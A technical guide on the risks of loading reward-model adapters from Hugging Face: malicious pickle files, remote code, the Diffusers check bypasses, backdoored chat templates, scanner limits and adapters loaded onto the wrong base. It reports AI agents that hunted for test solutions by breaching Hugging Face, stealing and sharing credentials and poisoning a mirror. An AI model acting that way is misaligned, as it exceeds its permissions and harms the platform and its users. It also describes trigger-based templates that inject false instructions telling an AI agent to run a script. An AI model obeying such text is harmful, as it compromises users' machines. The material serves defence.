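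In the first disclosure, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models", which was the most important finding for people who load models. The company made a stronger statement about its own container images and software packages, which it had "verified clean". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported only that the company had seen no evidence of tampering. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stated outright that nobody had tampered with public models, which Hugging Face had not claimed.

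The difference matters because the value of a finding of no evidence depends on how thorough the search was. The disclosure doesn't describe a comparison of every public model with hashes from before the intrusion. A change made with a publisher's stolen credentials would be hard to find in any case, because it would look like an ordinary update.

Later reports showed that the agents had gone further than the first disclosure indicated. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The agents entered the production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. In between, they accessed five customer datasets, an internal database, some source-code repositories and a stored secret containing 136 keys, and they obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit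 or package that had shipped through its software supply chain, but Dubach points out that this doesn't mean the agents couldn't write anything.

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face dataset servers. The agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and modified a private one, though Hugging Face never merged or released the change. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. OpenAI describes no altered model, but anyone with credentials like these could upload one under the publisher's name.

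Tampering with public models still seems unlikely. The agents were looking for test solutions, and most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) said that every destructive cloud command they sent was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. If the team has a copy of its own adapter or a list of its file hashes from before 10 July, it can compare that with the hub's current files, and a match would rule out a lasting change to them.

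Hugging Face's existing shareholders still own the hub. Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of the company, announced on 3 September 2026, is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu (2026). The US Justice Department is asking how the purchase would affect competition, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

### Internal mirrors

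An organisation can reduce its dependence on the hub by running an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of hub repositories and serves them under their original names. Setting the environment variable `HF_ENDPOINT` to the mirror's address directs Hugging Face's libraries there without code changes. Security staff can then review new models in one place, block a bad one for everyone and log who loaded what.

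How much a mirror helps depends on how models get into it. Some mirrors fetch a repository automatically when someone first requests it, so if a stranger has taken over the repository, they will pass on the stranger's files. A mirror that holds only versions approved by a reviewer avoids this, but corrections must also wait for approval. Either way, the organisation has to trust the mirror's software and administrators.

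OpenAI's report describes an attack on a mirror. The company used JFrog's Artifactory to give agents controlled access to software packages. Starting on 9 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory's cache of container images. A specially crafted request made Artifactory fetch an image from a repository that the agents controlled and store it under the name of a trusted image. A later request for the trusted image could have returned the substitute, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run it. A mirror for models could fail in the same way. The substitute would have the right name, so only a hash obtained from outside the mirror would expose it.

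Wherever a team loads from, it can record the repository name, commit hash, file hashes and date alongside its training code. A local folder with such a record is almost as easy to trace as a pinned load, but the last column of this table describes a folder without one.

| | Hub, by branch | Hub, by commit hash | Internal mirror | Unlabelled folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can change the files** | Anyone with write access, anyone who takes over a freed name, and the hub operator | Only the hub operator, and a hash check would expose the change | The mirror's administrators, and also the publisher if the mirror updates automatically | Anyone who can write to the folder |
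| **What record survives** | The repository name in the code, and the commit hash in the cache | The repository name and commit hash, plus the history while the repository exists | The repository name, the mirror's log and, if the mirror stores it, the commit hash | The files and their modification dates |
| **How a fix arrives** | At the next load, as does any harmful change | Someone reads the history and changes the hash in the code | The mirror updates automatically, or an administrator approves the new version | Someone hears of the fix, works out that it applies to this folder and replaces the files |
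| **Whether a third party can reproduce the run** | Only if the branch hasn't moved | Yes, while the repository is public | Only with access to the mirror, or if the same commit is on the public hub | Only if the team hands over the files |

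## Checkpoint files that run code when loaded

An adapter may run a stranger's code as soon as a script loads it, even if the team has pinned the right commit, kept its own copy and checked every hash. For many checkpoints, loading only copies numbers from disk into memory, but others contain instructions that the loading library also carries out. Those instructions run with the training script's permissions, so they can read the team's files, use its credentials and connect to the internet.

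Malicious code can be in the weights file, in Python files next to it, or in the chat template. The fake "tuned" Llama model that JFrog traced to an AI agent in November 2026 used all three. According to ThreatRoundup, its configuration file directed the loading library to the attacker's Python code, two `.bin` files held the same code in pickle form, and the chat template contained code meant to run commands during rendering. The Python code could still have run for a user who had blocked the pickle files.

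The code copied environment variables, which on a training machine often include passwords and access keys, and looked for a credential for the surrounding computing cluster. It then sent what it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The code first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after it was uploaded, so the agent published its own API key and database password.

### Pickle files

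A pickle file holds a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them as it reads the file. Some steps call a function by name. A weights file needs only a few harmless functions, such as the one that assembles an array of numbers, but the format accepts any function that Python can find on the machine, including those that start other programs. Any such program runs before the user has a model to inspect.

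With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch, the library that most language models run on, accepts only a short list of functions and data types when it reads these files and stops with an error at anything else. This has been the default since version 2.6, and ThreatRoundup notes that it blocks the pickle files in the JFrog case. In earlier versions, a crafted file could run code even with the setting on. Users also turn the setting off, because an old but harmless checkpoint may contain an object that isn't on the list, and the quickest way past the error is `weights_only=False`, which allows files to run code again.

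Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to run. Each file begins with a table that gives the name, number format, shape and position of each tensor (array of weights), and the rest is numbers. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program to the end.

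The format protects only the files that use it, and a repository may offer a pickle file instead. The team can make the load of its base model fail in that case:

```python
base = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "otherlab/base-8b", num_labels=1,
    revision="c71f0a935be8d26407a1f9c3e65b82d04f39a7be",
    use_safetensors=True,       # stop if the weights exist only as pickle
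    trust_remote_code=False)    # the default, written out so a change is visible
```

If examplelab offers only `adapter_model.bin`, the team has to open the pickle file once to convert it. They should do this with restricted loading on, in a container that has no credentials and no network connection. Hugging Face's offline mode isn't enough, because it only stops Hugging Face's own libraries from contacting the hub. The converted file will contain the same weights, including any faults.

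Hugging Face also scans uploaded pickle files with Picklescan, which looks for dangerous functions without running them. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that Picklescan missed. Each opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format and damaged the pickle data partway through. Picklescan reported an error at the damaged point but overlooked the dangerous function before it. Python follows the instructions in a pickle file in order, so it would have called that function before reaching the damage.

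Screenshots suggest that the two repositories had been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. The harm was probably small, because PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open the unusual format, and the researcher who found the models thought they looked like a test of the method.

### Python files and `trust_remote_code`

The Transformers library includes code for common architectures. A publisher whose model uses a different architecture can put Python files in the repository and name them in the `auto_map` entry of `config.json`. Tens of thousands of published repositories contain custom code. A reward model might need it for an unusual scoring layer, such as one that combines separate scores for helpfulness and accuracy.

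Transformers runs a model's own Python files only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. It runs them before it reads any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect against malicious code in these files. Leaving the setting off is a good safeguard for a model with a standard architecture, which works without it. A model that needs its own code won't load, so the team must either read the code or choose another model.

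A custom scoring layer rarely takes more than a few hundred lines, so reading the code is feasible. The team should look for anything a scoring layer doesn't need, such as network connections, environment variables or operating system commands, and then pin the commit it has read. If `auto_map` refers to Python files in a second repository, the team also needs to pin those, using the separate `code_revision` argument.

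Even pinned code can change its behaviour if it downloads something when it runs. The script in the fake OpenAI repository fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers could therefore change what the script did without touching the repository, even for users who had pinned it to a commit hash.

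### The Diffusers flaws

A user who leaves `trust_remote_code` off also relies on the library to enforce the setting. The image-generation library Diffusers has the same setting, and researchers at the security company Zafran found that crafted repositories could bypass it.

Diffusers made two requests to load a model from the hub. It first downloaded the configuration and checked whether the model contained custom code that the user hadn't allowed. It then downloaded the remaining files and ran any custom code it found, without checking again. Zafran, quoted by The Hacker News, said the root cause was a trust check that "lives entirely in the first phase". The severity scores below are on a scale from 0 to 10.

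| Flaw | Severity | How code got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The check overlooked a Python file with a particular name |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The repository changed between the two requests |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The code came from a second repository or a local directory, so the load bypassed the check |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* points out that the owner of a popular repository could exploit the timing flaw without having to time the change to each download. Switching the files back and forth every few seconds would catch some of the users, and each of them would still receive a working model. Pinning a commit hash should prevent this, because both requests then refer to the same files.

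Pinning would not have helped with a local directory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that the `trust_remote_code` check was part of the download function. Diffusers therefore skipped it when loading a model already on disk. According to Redgem (2026), custom component files in a local snapshot could run code even when the user had passed `trust_remote_code=False`. A team that had copied a model to its own disk for safety would have lost this protection.

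Version 0.38.0, released in early May 2026, fixed all three flaws. GitLab's advisory on CVE-2026-44513 is dated 7 May, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), which records the timing flaw, is dated 15 July. Zafran published its research on 27 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. A team that waited for news of the research would have stayed exposed until late July, though it could have installed the fix in May by following security advisories. The maintainers recommend that anyone who can't update check a local snapshot for unexpected `.py` files before loading it. This check takes seconds for a reward-model adapter, which normally has no `.py` files.

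The 0.38.0 release fixes only Diffusers. A team would load a reward model with Transformers and PEFT, which are separate packages, so it has to follow their security advisories and update them separately.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program, written in a language called Jinja, that can loop over the turns of a conversation, test conditions and insert text. It isn't supposed to access the operating system, but some software renders templates with the full version of Jinja, which lets a malicious template access Python and run commands. JFrog lists one publicly known case in which loading a model in the GGUF format allowed this. (GGUF is a format for running models on personal computers that puts weights, settings and template in one file.) The fault was in llama-cpp-python, and version 0.2.72 fixed it.

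Transformers renders templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks the escape attempted in the JFrog case. ThreatRoundup warns that servers using plain Jinja lack this protection. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with similar faults. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), a malicious dataset used a loader that ran remote code and a template injection in the dataset's configuration. Hugging Face has since closed both routes in its own processing software.

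A sandbox doesn't restrict what a template writes into the conversation. The five GGUF models that Malspark found relied on this. In three of them, from the account `timdedid`, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script. The trigger was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so almost any user would have typed it eventually.

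The other two, from the account `Mir2k`, had a Windows program of about 11 MB after the last tensor, where software that runs GGUF models never reads. The command that the rewritten template added to each answer would extract and start the program. 黃 describes these models' early versions as clean, but ThreatRoundup reports that copies downloaded before 26 November already contained the program and lacked only the trigger. Someone who had pinned an early commit would have had dormant malware on disk.

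The template trick also works on models in safetensors format, because their templates are in a separate file. A reward model's template could add a sentence of praise to every response that mentions a certain product, and the model would then score text that the policy never wrote. The template can't make a reward model print a command, because the model returns only a number.

Pillar Security, an AI security company, tested how reliably altered templates work across 18 models and four inference engines (programs that run models). The company's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports that results varied by less than 5% between engines. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model answered that he was to enter the priesthood. With the trigger, the model answered just as fluently that he was to be a doctor. The altered files passed every automated scan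 that Hugging Face applied.

The best defence at present is to read the template. The team can display it without rendering it, using `print(tokenizer.chat_template)`, and look for conditions that depend on particular words in a message. The team should read the downloaded copy, because Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes repositories that display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one. Replacing the template with one from the base model's publisher is safer only if examplelab trained the adapter with that template. Otherwise the reward model receives text in a format it wasn't trained on, and its scores may shift.

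### What scans count and what they miss

Düzgün published the Malspark scan, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. Together they had 2,428 downloads by the next day, from at most that many people. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, which Malspark's tool, `gguf-radar`, checks for hidden bytes and altered templates. The rate among those repositories is about one in 45,000. The rate across all repositories, about one in 650,000, is too reassuring because most of them had no files the tool could check. The scan provides no rate for malicious pickle files or Python scripts, which are outside the tool's scope.

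*Canary*, an anonymous project, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, about six times Malspark's rate. Part of the gap may be because *Canary* also counts templates that suppress content or respond to what the user typed. Some of the 24 may also have been removed before Malspark's count.

The largest figures come from the security company Protect AI, whose scan found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to AI Shield Daily (2026). These issues are warnings, which an unusual but harmless function can trigger. When JFrog announced a scanning partnership with Hugging Face, it complained of a "staggering" rate of false positives in existing scanners and claimed that its own product had cut them by 96% (JFrog, 2025). Most of the 51,700 models are probably harmless, but no one can tell how many from the published totals.

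JFrog's report on the AI agent doesn't give a rate either, because it covers a single account. JFrog also published two detection rules, which can find copies of that campaign's files in a team's cache but may miss a new attack. An attacker can easily evade a scanner, as the agent's second model shows. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning.

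Some malicious repositories contain no malware. The November campaign that advertised game cheats included at least 201 model repositories, according to TechRadar. Some were empty and others showed imitation pages. The malware was on an outside website, so even a perfect scanner of model files would have passed all of them.

A scanner warning is a good reason not to load a file until someone has explained the warning. A pass means that the scanner found none of the patterns it checks for. The team in the example would have better grounds than a pass for claiming that loading the adapter runs no hidden code if the weights are in a safetensors file, there are no Python files, someone has read the template, and the libraries are up to date.

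A scanner can recognise a dangerous function by its name, but it has no comparable way to recognise weights that give wrong answers higher scores. Suppose examplelab swapped the chosen and rejected responses in its training data by mistake. Its adapter is in safetensors format and correctly passes every scanner, because the file contains only numbers. But the reward model gives worse answers higher scores, and a policy trained against it will learn to write them. Someone could also produce this fault on purpose. *Mind the Gap* describes models whose weights appear harmless at full precision but generate insecure code after compression to GGUF.

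## The stated base model and whether an adapter fits it

An adapter that contains no hidden code can still give wrong scores if the team loads it onto the wrong base model. Its weights are corrections to the weights of one particular base, and they have a different effect when added to another. The loading library checks little beyond whether the sizes match, so the team has to find out which base examplelab used and load the same one.

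### Where a checkpoint states its base

The metadata at the top of the model card has a `base_model` field. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, this field holds a repository name such as `otherlab/base-8b`, or a list of names if the model is a merge of several others. The hub uses it to display the base on the model's page. The documented format has no way to specify a revision.

Publishers can leave the `base_model` field empty or, as Hugging Face's *Building a model card* points out, omit the whole card. Someone other than the publisher may also fill in the field. For example, nielsr, a member of Hugging Face's staff, proposed adding a `base_model` entry to a repository in the pull request *Add metadata and improve model card*.

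The loading code relies on `adapter_config.json`, where Hugging Face's PEFT library normally fills in the base model's name. In PEFT's source code, the function that attaches a new adapter to a model copies the name or path the model was loaded from into `base_model_name_or_path`, which prevents typing errors. The revision is a separate, optional argument of the same function, and if the publisher omits it, the saved adapter will load the base model from `main`. A publisher who pinned the base model's revision during training can therefore still release an adapter with an empty revision entry.

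If the card and the settings file list the same base model, the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Hugging Face documents that PEFT can also write the base model's name into the card, so both entries may have come from the same line of the publisher's script.

Neither entry has any effect if the team loads the base itself and passes it to PEFT, which is the way to pin both parts. The team then controls the revision but must also choose the base. PEFT applies the adapter to whatever model it receives without comparing names, so a wrong name in the team's script can go unnoticed.

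A reward model published as a full checkpoint has no adapter settings, but its `config.json` may contain a similar clue to its base model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `bigjoedata/rockchatbot`, a chatbot whose `config.json` lists `microsoft/DialoGPT-small` under `_name_or_path`.

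### Bases recorded as local paths

If examplelab loaded the base from its own disk, PEFT records the base's path on that disk. The result on the team's machine depends on the form of that path.

| Entry in `adapter_config.json` | Result on another machine |
|---|---|
| `/home/ana/base-8b` | Usually an error, because the folder doesn't exist |
| `models/base-8b` | A request to the hub account `models`, if there is no such folder |
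| `/data/models/base-8b` | Whatever the team keeps in that folder, if it has one with the same name |
| `./sft-out/checkpoint-1500` | Usually an error, and the base may never have been public |

The error in the first row is the best outcome, because the team then knows it has to find the base some other way. In the third row, the load succeeds, but the team may have an older release of the base or a version a colleague has trained further.

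The case in the last row could easily occur with reward models, which often start from the developer's own supervised fine-tuned model. If examplelab released only the adapter, nobody else could assemble the reward model correctly, because loading the adapter onto the public model that examplelab started from would leave out the supervised fine-tuning. When users can't obtain the base model, Hugging Face suggests merging the adapter into it and publishing the complete weights.

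### How complete the records are

Most models on the hub have no stated base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a `base_model` tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models (29.6%). Some of the rest were trained from scratch, so they have no base model to list.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) looked for the base in the model cards of more than 800,000 models. About 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the base. The remaining cards often named only the original ancestor and not the direct parent, the model the publisher had started from. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models, perhaps 165,000, had a card that named the direct parent.

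Naming only the original base model on a card does little harm for a complete model, but it can lead a user to load an adapter onto the wrong base and get poor results. Suppose examplelab trained its adapter on otherlab's chat version of the base, and a user relies on a card that mentions only the original. The two versions have the same shape, so the adapter loads onto either.

In November 2026, *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* tested how often the text of a model card identifies the base model. A simple program listed the model names in the cards of 2,055 derived models whose bases were known from an existing benchmark. The list included the correct base for 54.3% of them, nearly always as the first name.

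None of these studies compares the stated base with the weights, so they show how often a statement is missing or vague but not how often it is false. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the hub's field as "optional and unverified".

### How LoRA changes a base model

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common kind of adapter. For each layer that it changes, it adds the product of two small matrices to the base model's weight matrix $W_0$:

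$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$. The rank $r$ is small, such as 8 or 16, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ layer and a rank of 16, the adapter file stores 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the base.

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the sum gives good scores with one particular $W_0$. If someone later loads them onto a different matrix of the same shape, the addition is still valid, so it doesn't cause the library to raise an error.

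A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the damage. Let

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\alpha}{r}=1$$

The score head, the final layer that turns the model's output into one number, has weights $(1,-1)$, so it subtracts the second value from the first. It receives $(2,1)$ for one response and $(1,2)$ for another.

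On the correct base, the adapted matrix has 1.5 and 1 on its diagonal. The first response becomes $(3,1)$ and scores 2, while the second becomes $(1.5,2)$ and scores −0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply a 92% chance that a person prefers the first response.

Now put the same adapter and head on another base, one that swaps the two inputs:

$$W_0'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_0'+BA=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

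The first response becomes $(2,2)$ and scores 0. The second becomes $(2.5,1)$ and scores 1.5. This reverses the preference, and the chance that the first response is preferred falls to 18%. A policy trained against these scores would learn to write the kind of response that examplelab's annotators rejected.

The second base isn't defective. It carries the same information as the first in the opposite order, as an independently trained model might. The arithmetic shows where the error comes from:

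| | Correct base, first response | Correct base, second response | Other base, first response | Other base, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the base | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| From the adapter | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **2** | **−0.5** | **0** | **1.5** |

The adapter contributes the same amount in both cases, but most of the preference came from the base. In a real model with dozens of layers, the adapter's contribution changes too, because each layer receives the previous layer's altered output.

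Full-size reward models also get some of their preferences from the base model. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on different bases with identical data and settings, and the difference between Gemma and Llama persisted. They traced it to the probabilities the base models assigned to words before reward-model training.

### Bases with the same shape

If the base model's dimensions don't match the adapter's, PEFT stops with an error about mismatched sizes. But some programs carry on. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) describes loading a style adapter for the image model Stable Diffusion XL onto the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 in ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows. ComfyUI prints warnings about sizes but still produces a picture. Most of the adapter's weights don't attach, so the style is faint or absent.

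Many unrelated language models share an architecture. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested seven independently trained models that use the architecture of Meta's LLaMA-2, including versions of OpenLLaMA, Baichuan and Yi. Neighbouring releases of the same model are easier to confuse.

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) describe a Hugging Face page that presented an adapter as suitable for Llama 3.1, although its `adapter_config.json` and the repository's name, `Blackroot/Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA`, both gave the base as Llama 3. The adapter still loaded onto Llama 3.1 without difficulty.

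The researchers were studying the effect of adding several adapters to one model. With four suitable adapters, Llama 3.1 solved 61.5% of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. When they added the Llama 3 adapter as a fifth, the result fell to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to the mismatch, but the experiment did not include a run of this adapter on Llama 3. Its changes to the weights were also nearly three times as large as those of the largest suitable adapter, so it might have hurt performance on Llama 3 too.

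A quick look at the outputs would have missed the mismatch. On ten short prompts, the model's most likely next token was the same with and without the mismatched adapter 80% of the time, which is within the 60% to 80% range for the four suitable adapters. Comparing the base model name in the settings file with the name of the loaded base was enough to catch the mismatch.

In the same paper, a search by model name often returned adapters for a different version. The researchers searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B v0.3, took a random 40 results for each, and were able to load 62 of the 80. Of those 62, 41 (66%) declared a different base from the one in the search. None of the 40 Mistral results was for v0.3. The 66% is not a rate of false statements, because it includes adapters correctly labelled as being for Mistral v0.2.

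An adapter can also be applied to the right base model at the wrong strength. The `use_rslora` setting in `adapter_config.json` selects a variant of LoRA that multiplies the adapter's update by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of $\alpha/r$. If someone converts such an adapter from another format and omits the setting, PEFT uses the ordinary formula, so with $\alpha = r = 16$ the multiplier is 1 instead of 4. In its conversion guide, Hugging Face advises readers who don't know what `use_rslora` does to leave it out, which is safe only if the original adapter didn't use it.

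### Missing score heads

When a program loads an ordinary base model as a reward model, Transformers creates the missing score head with random weights. PEFT's `modules_to_save` setting lists the layers to train in full and save with the adapter. According to Hugging Face, a randomly created layer left off that list isn't saved, and the next load creates a different random one.

The publisher may not notice if the head is missing from the list. PEFT then keeps the head's random weights fixed during training and adjusts only the LoRA matrices. Training can fit these matrices to an arbitrary fixed head, so the model may do well on a benchmark until examplelab closes the program. Closing it discards the head to which the adapter was fitted.

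In the toy case, the correct layer turned the two responses into $(3,1)$ and $(1.5,2)$. With a new head of $(0.2, 0.9)$, they score 1.5 and 2.1, so the preference reverses even though the base and adapter are both correct. For any random head without a constant term, the head with all signs flipped is equally likely and reverses every preference. The expected accuracy over many loads is therefore 50%, but the accuracy of a single load may be well above that.

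PEFT tries to infer the head's name from the `task_type` setting. This works for models that follow the usual naming scheme, but Hugging Face advises checking the result. A publisher who copies a LoRA configuration from a text-generation project may also copy a task type that has no score head.

Transformers prints a warning when it creates random weights, but with an adapter the warning doesn't show whether the final model has a trained head. A user quoted it in the forum thread *PEFT for Token Classification with Large Language Models* after loading Microsoft's Phi-3 in the ordinary way, before any training. The team will see a similar message whenever it loads its base model as a reward model, because the base has no head. PEFT then replaces the random head with the adapter's, if the adapter contains one. Otherwise the random head stays, and the log may look much the same. For a full reward-model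 checkpoint, the same warning about the score head means that something is wrong.

The team can settle the question by looking inside the adapter file, which takes no time and loads no model:

```python
from peft import PeftConfig
from safetensors import safe_open

cfg = PeftConfig.from_pretrained("./rm-adapter")
print(cfg.base_model_name_or_path, cfg.revision, cfg.modules_to_save)

with safe_open("./rm-adapter/adapter_model.safetensors", framework="pt") as f:
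    print([name for name in f.keys() if "lora_" not in name])
```

For a Llama-style reward model, the last line should print a name that ends in `score.weight`. Other architectures may call the layer `classifier`. An empty list usually means the head is missing.

Loading the adapter twice and comparing the scores is less reliable, because many training scripts set a fixed random seed, which can produce the same randomly initialized head every time.

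### Tokenizers, padding and chat templates

A tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, and the model uses that number to look up a row of weights. With a different tokenizer, the same sentence can lead to different rows. When an adapter came with tokenizer files, Aharon and colleagues compared the hashes of those files with the hashes of the base model's. The Llama 3 adapter passed this check, so passing doesn't show that the stated base is right.

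Padding causes a subtler fault. To score several responses at once, a program lengthens the shorter ones with a padding token, which the model has to ignore. For Llama-style reward models, Transformers takes the score from the last token of the response, which it finds by looking for the last token that isn't the padding token in the model's configuration. The tokenizer's padding token is set separately, and if the two differ, the model reads the score from the padding instead. A short response may then score differently depending on what else is in the batch. The team can test for this by scoring a short response alone and then together with a long one.

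Many language models have no padding token, so developers often reuse the end-of-text token. Transformers then skips the real end-of-text token along with the padding and reads the score one token too early. This makes no difference if examplelab also reused the token during training. If examplelab used a separate padding token, the score head learned to produce the score at the end-of-text token, but the team would be reading it from the token before.

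A missing or different chat template can have a large effect. Aharon and colleagues ran Mistral 7B v0.3 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and sent each problem as plain text. The model solved 4.3%, although its published result is about 30%. They attributed the gap to the missing chat template but didn't repeat the test with one. Llama 3.1 reached its published score under the same conditions, so a setup that works for one model may not work for another. The experiment measured generated programs, and a reward model's scores may be more or less sensitive to the template.

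The tokenizer and template that come with the adapter are the best starting point because they are the most likely to match the ones used in training. If examplelab included neither, the team has to take them from the base and hope that examplelab trained with the same ones. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, tells publishers of adapters to document the template along with the exact base and revision.

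### Moved branches and numerical precision

If the revision entry is empty and otherlab has updated `main`, the adapter loads onto weights that examplelab never used. The new weights may be close to the old ones, in which case the scores change a little, or they may come from a new training run.

The commit history can narrow down the original revision. If examplelab uploaded the adapter in March, the latest commit in otherlab's repository before the upload is a reasonable guess. It could be wrong, because examplelab may have trained on a copy it downloaded months earlier.

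The same revision can be loaded at different precisions. Models usually store each weight in one of two 16-bit formats, float16 or bfloat16. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring values are about 0.002 apart in float16 and 0.016 apart in bfloat16, so two responses with scores of 2.000 and 2.006 keep their order in float16 but receive the same score in bfloat16. If the rounding happens only at the end, this affects only near-ties. Rounding inside the model can shift a score by more, because errors carry from one layer to the next.

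For a lightly trained model, rounding isn't always small compared with the effect of training. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, which stores its weights in bfloat16, while its parent, Llama-2-7b, uses float16. Fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their tool classed the model as a copy of its parent in another format.

Developers short of memory often train an adapter on a base compressed to 4 bits per weight. The adapter then learns partly to compensate for the compression errors, and it still applies that compensation on the uncompressed base, which doesn't have those errors. The team should therefore load the base with the same compression, which PEFT can record in the model card, at least for its first comparison.

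### Checking the fit

The checks below run roughly from weakest to strongest, although each of the first three can catch faults that the others miss.

| Fault | Shapes and configuration | File hashes of the base | Load warnings | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base of another shape** | Caught | Caught | Error | The load fails first |
| **Wrong base of the same shape** | Caught if the recorded name is right and someone compares it | Caught if the publisher recorded hashes | Missed | Caught if scores shift |
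| **Missing score head** | Caught by listing the file's contents | Missed | Unclear for an adapter | Caught |
| **Different tokenizer, padding or template** | Caught if someone compares the files | Missed unless the hashes include these files | Usually missed | Caught if the test inputs are affected |
| **Moved branch** | Usually missed | Caught if the publisher recorded hashes | Missed | Caught if scores shift |
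| **Different precision** | Caught if the settings record it | Missed if the change happens at loading | Missed | Caught if the tolerance is small |

Shapes and settings are worth checking first because the check takes a minute and requires nothing from the publisher. A comparison of base model names should use the full name and version, as the Llama 3 case shows. Even then, it can raise a false alarm, because an exact copy of a base model under another account has a different name.

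File hashes don't depend on the base model's name, but they can confirm that the team has the right base only if examplelab recorded them during training. The check needs to cover every weights file. Aharon and colleagues hash the configuration and only the first three weights files, which would miss a change in the fourth file of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A mismatch could mean that the team has an unrelated model, or only that the same weights were saved in another format or split into different files.

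Load warnings can reveal missing or leftover weights, which hashes of the base cannot. The warnings depend on the weights' names and sizes, so a wrong base that matches on both triggers no warning. Another check is to compare the scores with the adapter on and off. If they are identical, the adapter either failed to attach or has no effect. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter advertised as a coding specialist whose changes were so small that the model's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error.

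The strongest check is to reproduce the publisher's scores for the assembled reward model. Examplelab would publish a fixed list of conversations with their scores, the precision and the library versions, and the team would run the same conversations through its own copy. In the toy case, examplelab's list would contain scores of 2 and −0.5, and a team with the wrong base would get 0 and 1.5. The short-prompt test that missed the Llama 3 adapter had no correct outputs to check against, since it only compared the model with and without the adapter.

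The list should include conversations likely to expose a fault: long and short responses in one batch to test padding, several turns and a system message to test the template, and unusual characters to test the tokenizer. It should contain the conversations themselves rather than token IDs, which would bypass the tokenizer and template.

The team can't expect scores to match exactly, because both hardware and software versions can affect them. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) studies the small differences that arise when one model runs on hardware from different vendors. When Aharon and colleagues repeated their four-adapter test with newer evaluation software, the result rose from 60.3% to 61.5%. For scores around 2 in bfloat16, rounding could plausibly cause differences of a few hundredths. A difference of 0.5, or a clear preference that reverses,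 needs another explanation. If every score is off by the same amount, the preferences are unchanged, but the team still has something different from what examplelab measured.

Few publishers are likely to provide such a list. The team can ask examplelab for one, or rerun the benchmark from the model card on the same pairs. A benchmark result is a weaker reference, because two models can reach the same accuracy while getting different pairs right. If no result is published, the team can score fifty pairs in which one response is obviously better. This would reveal a reversed preference and probably a randomly initialized head, but not a slightly different revision of the base model.

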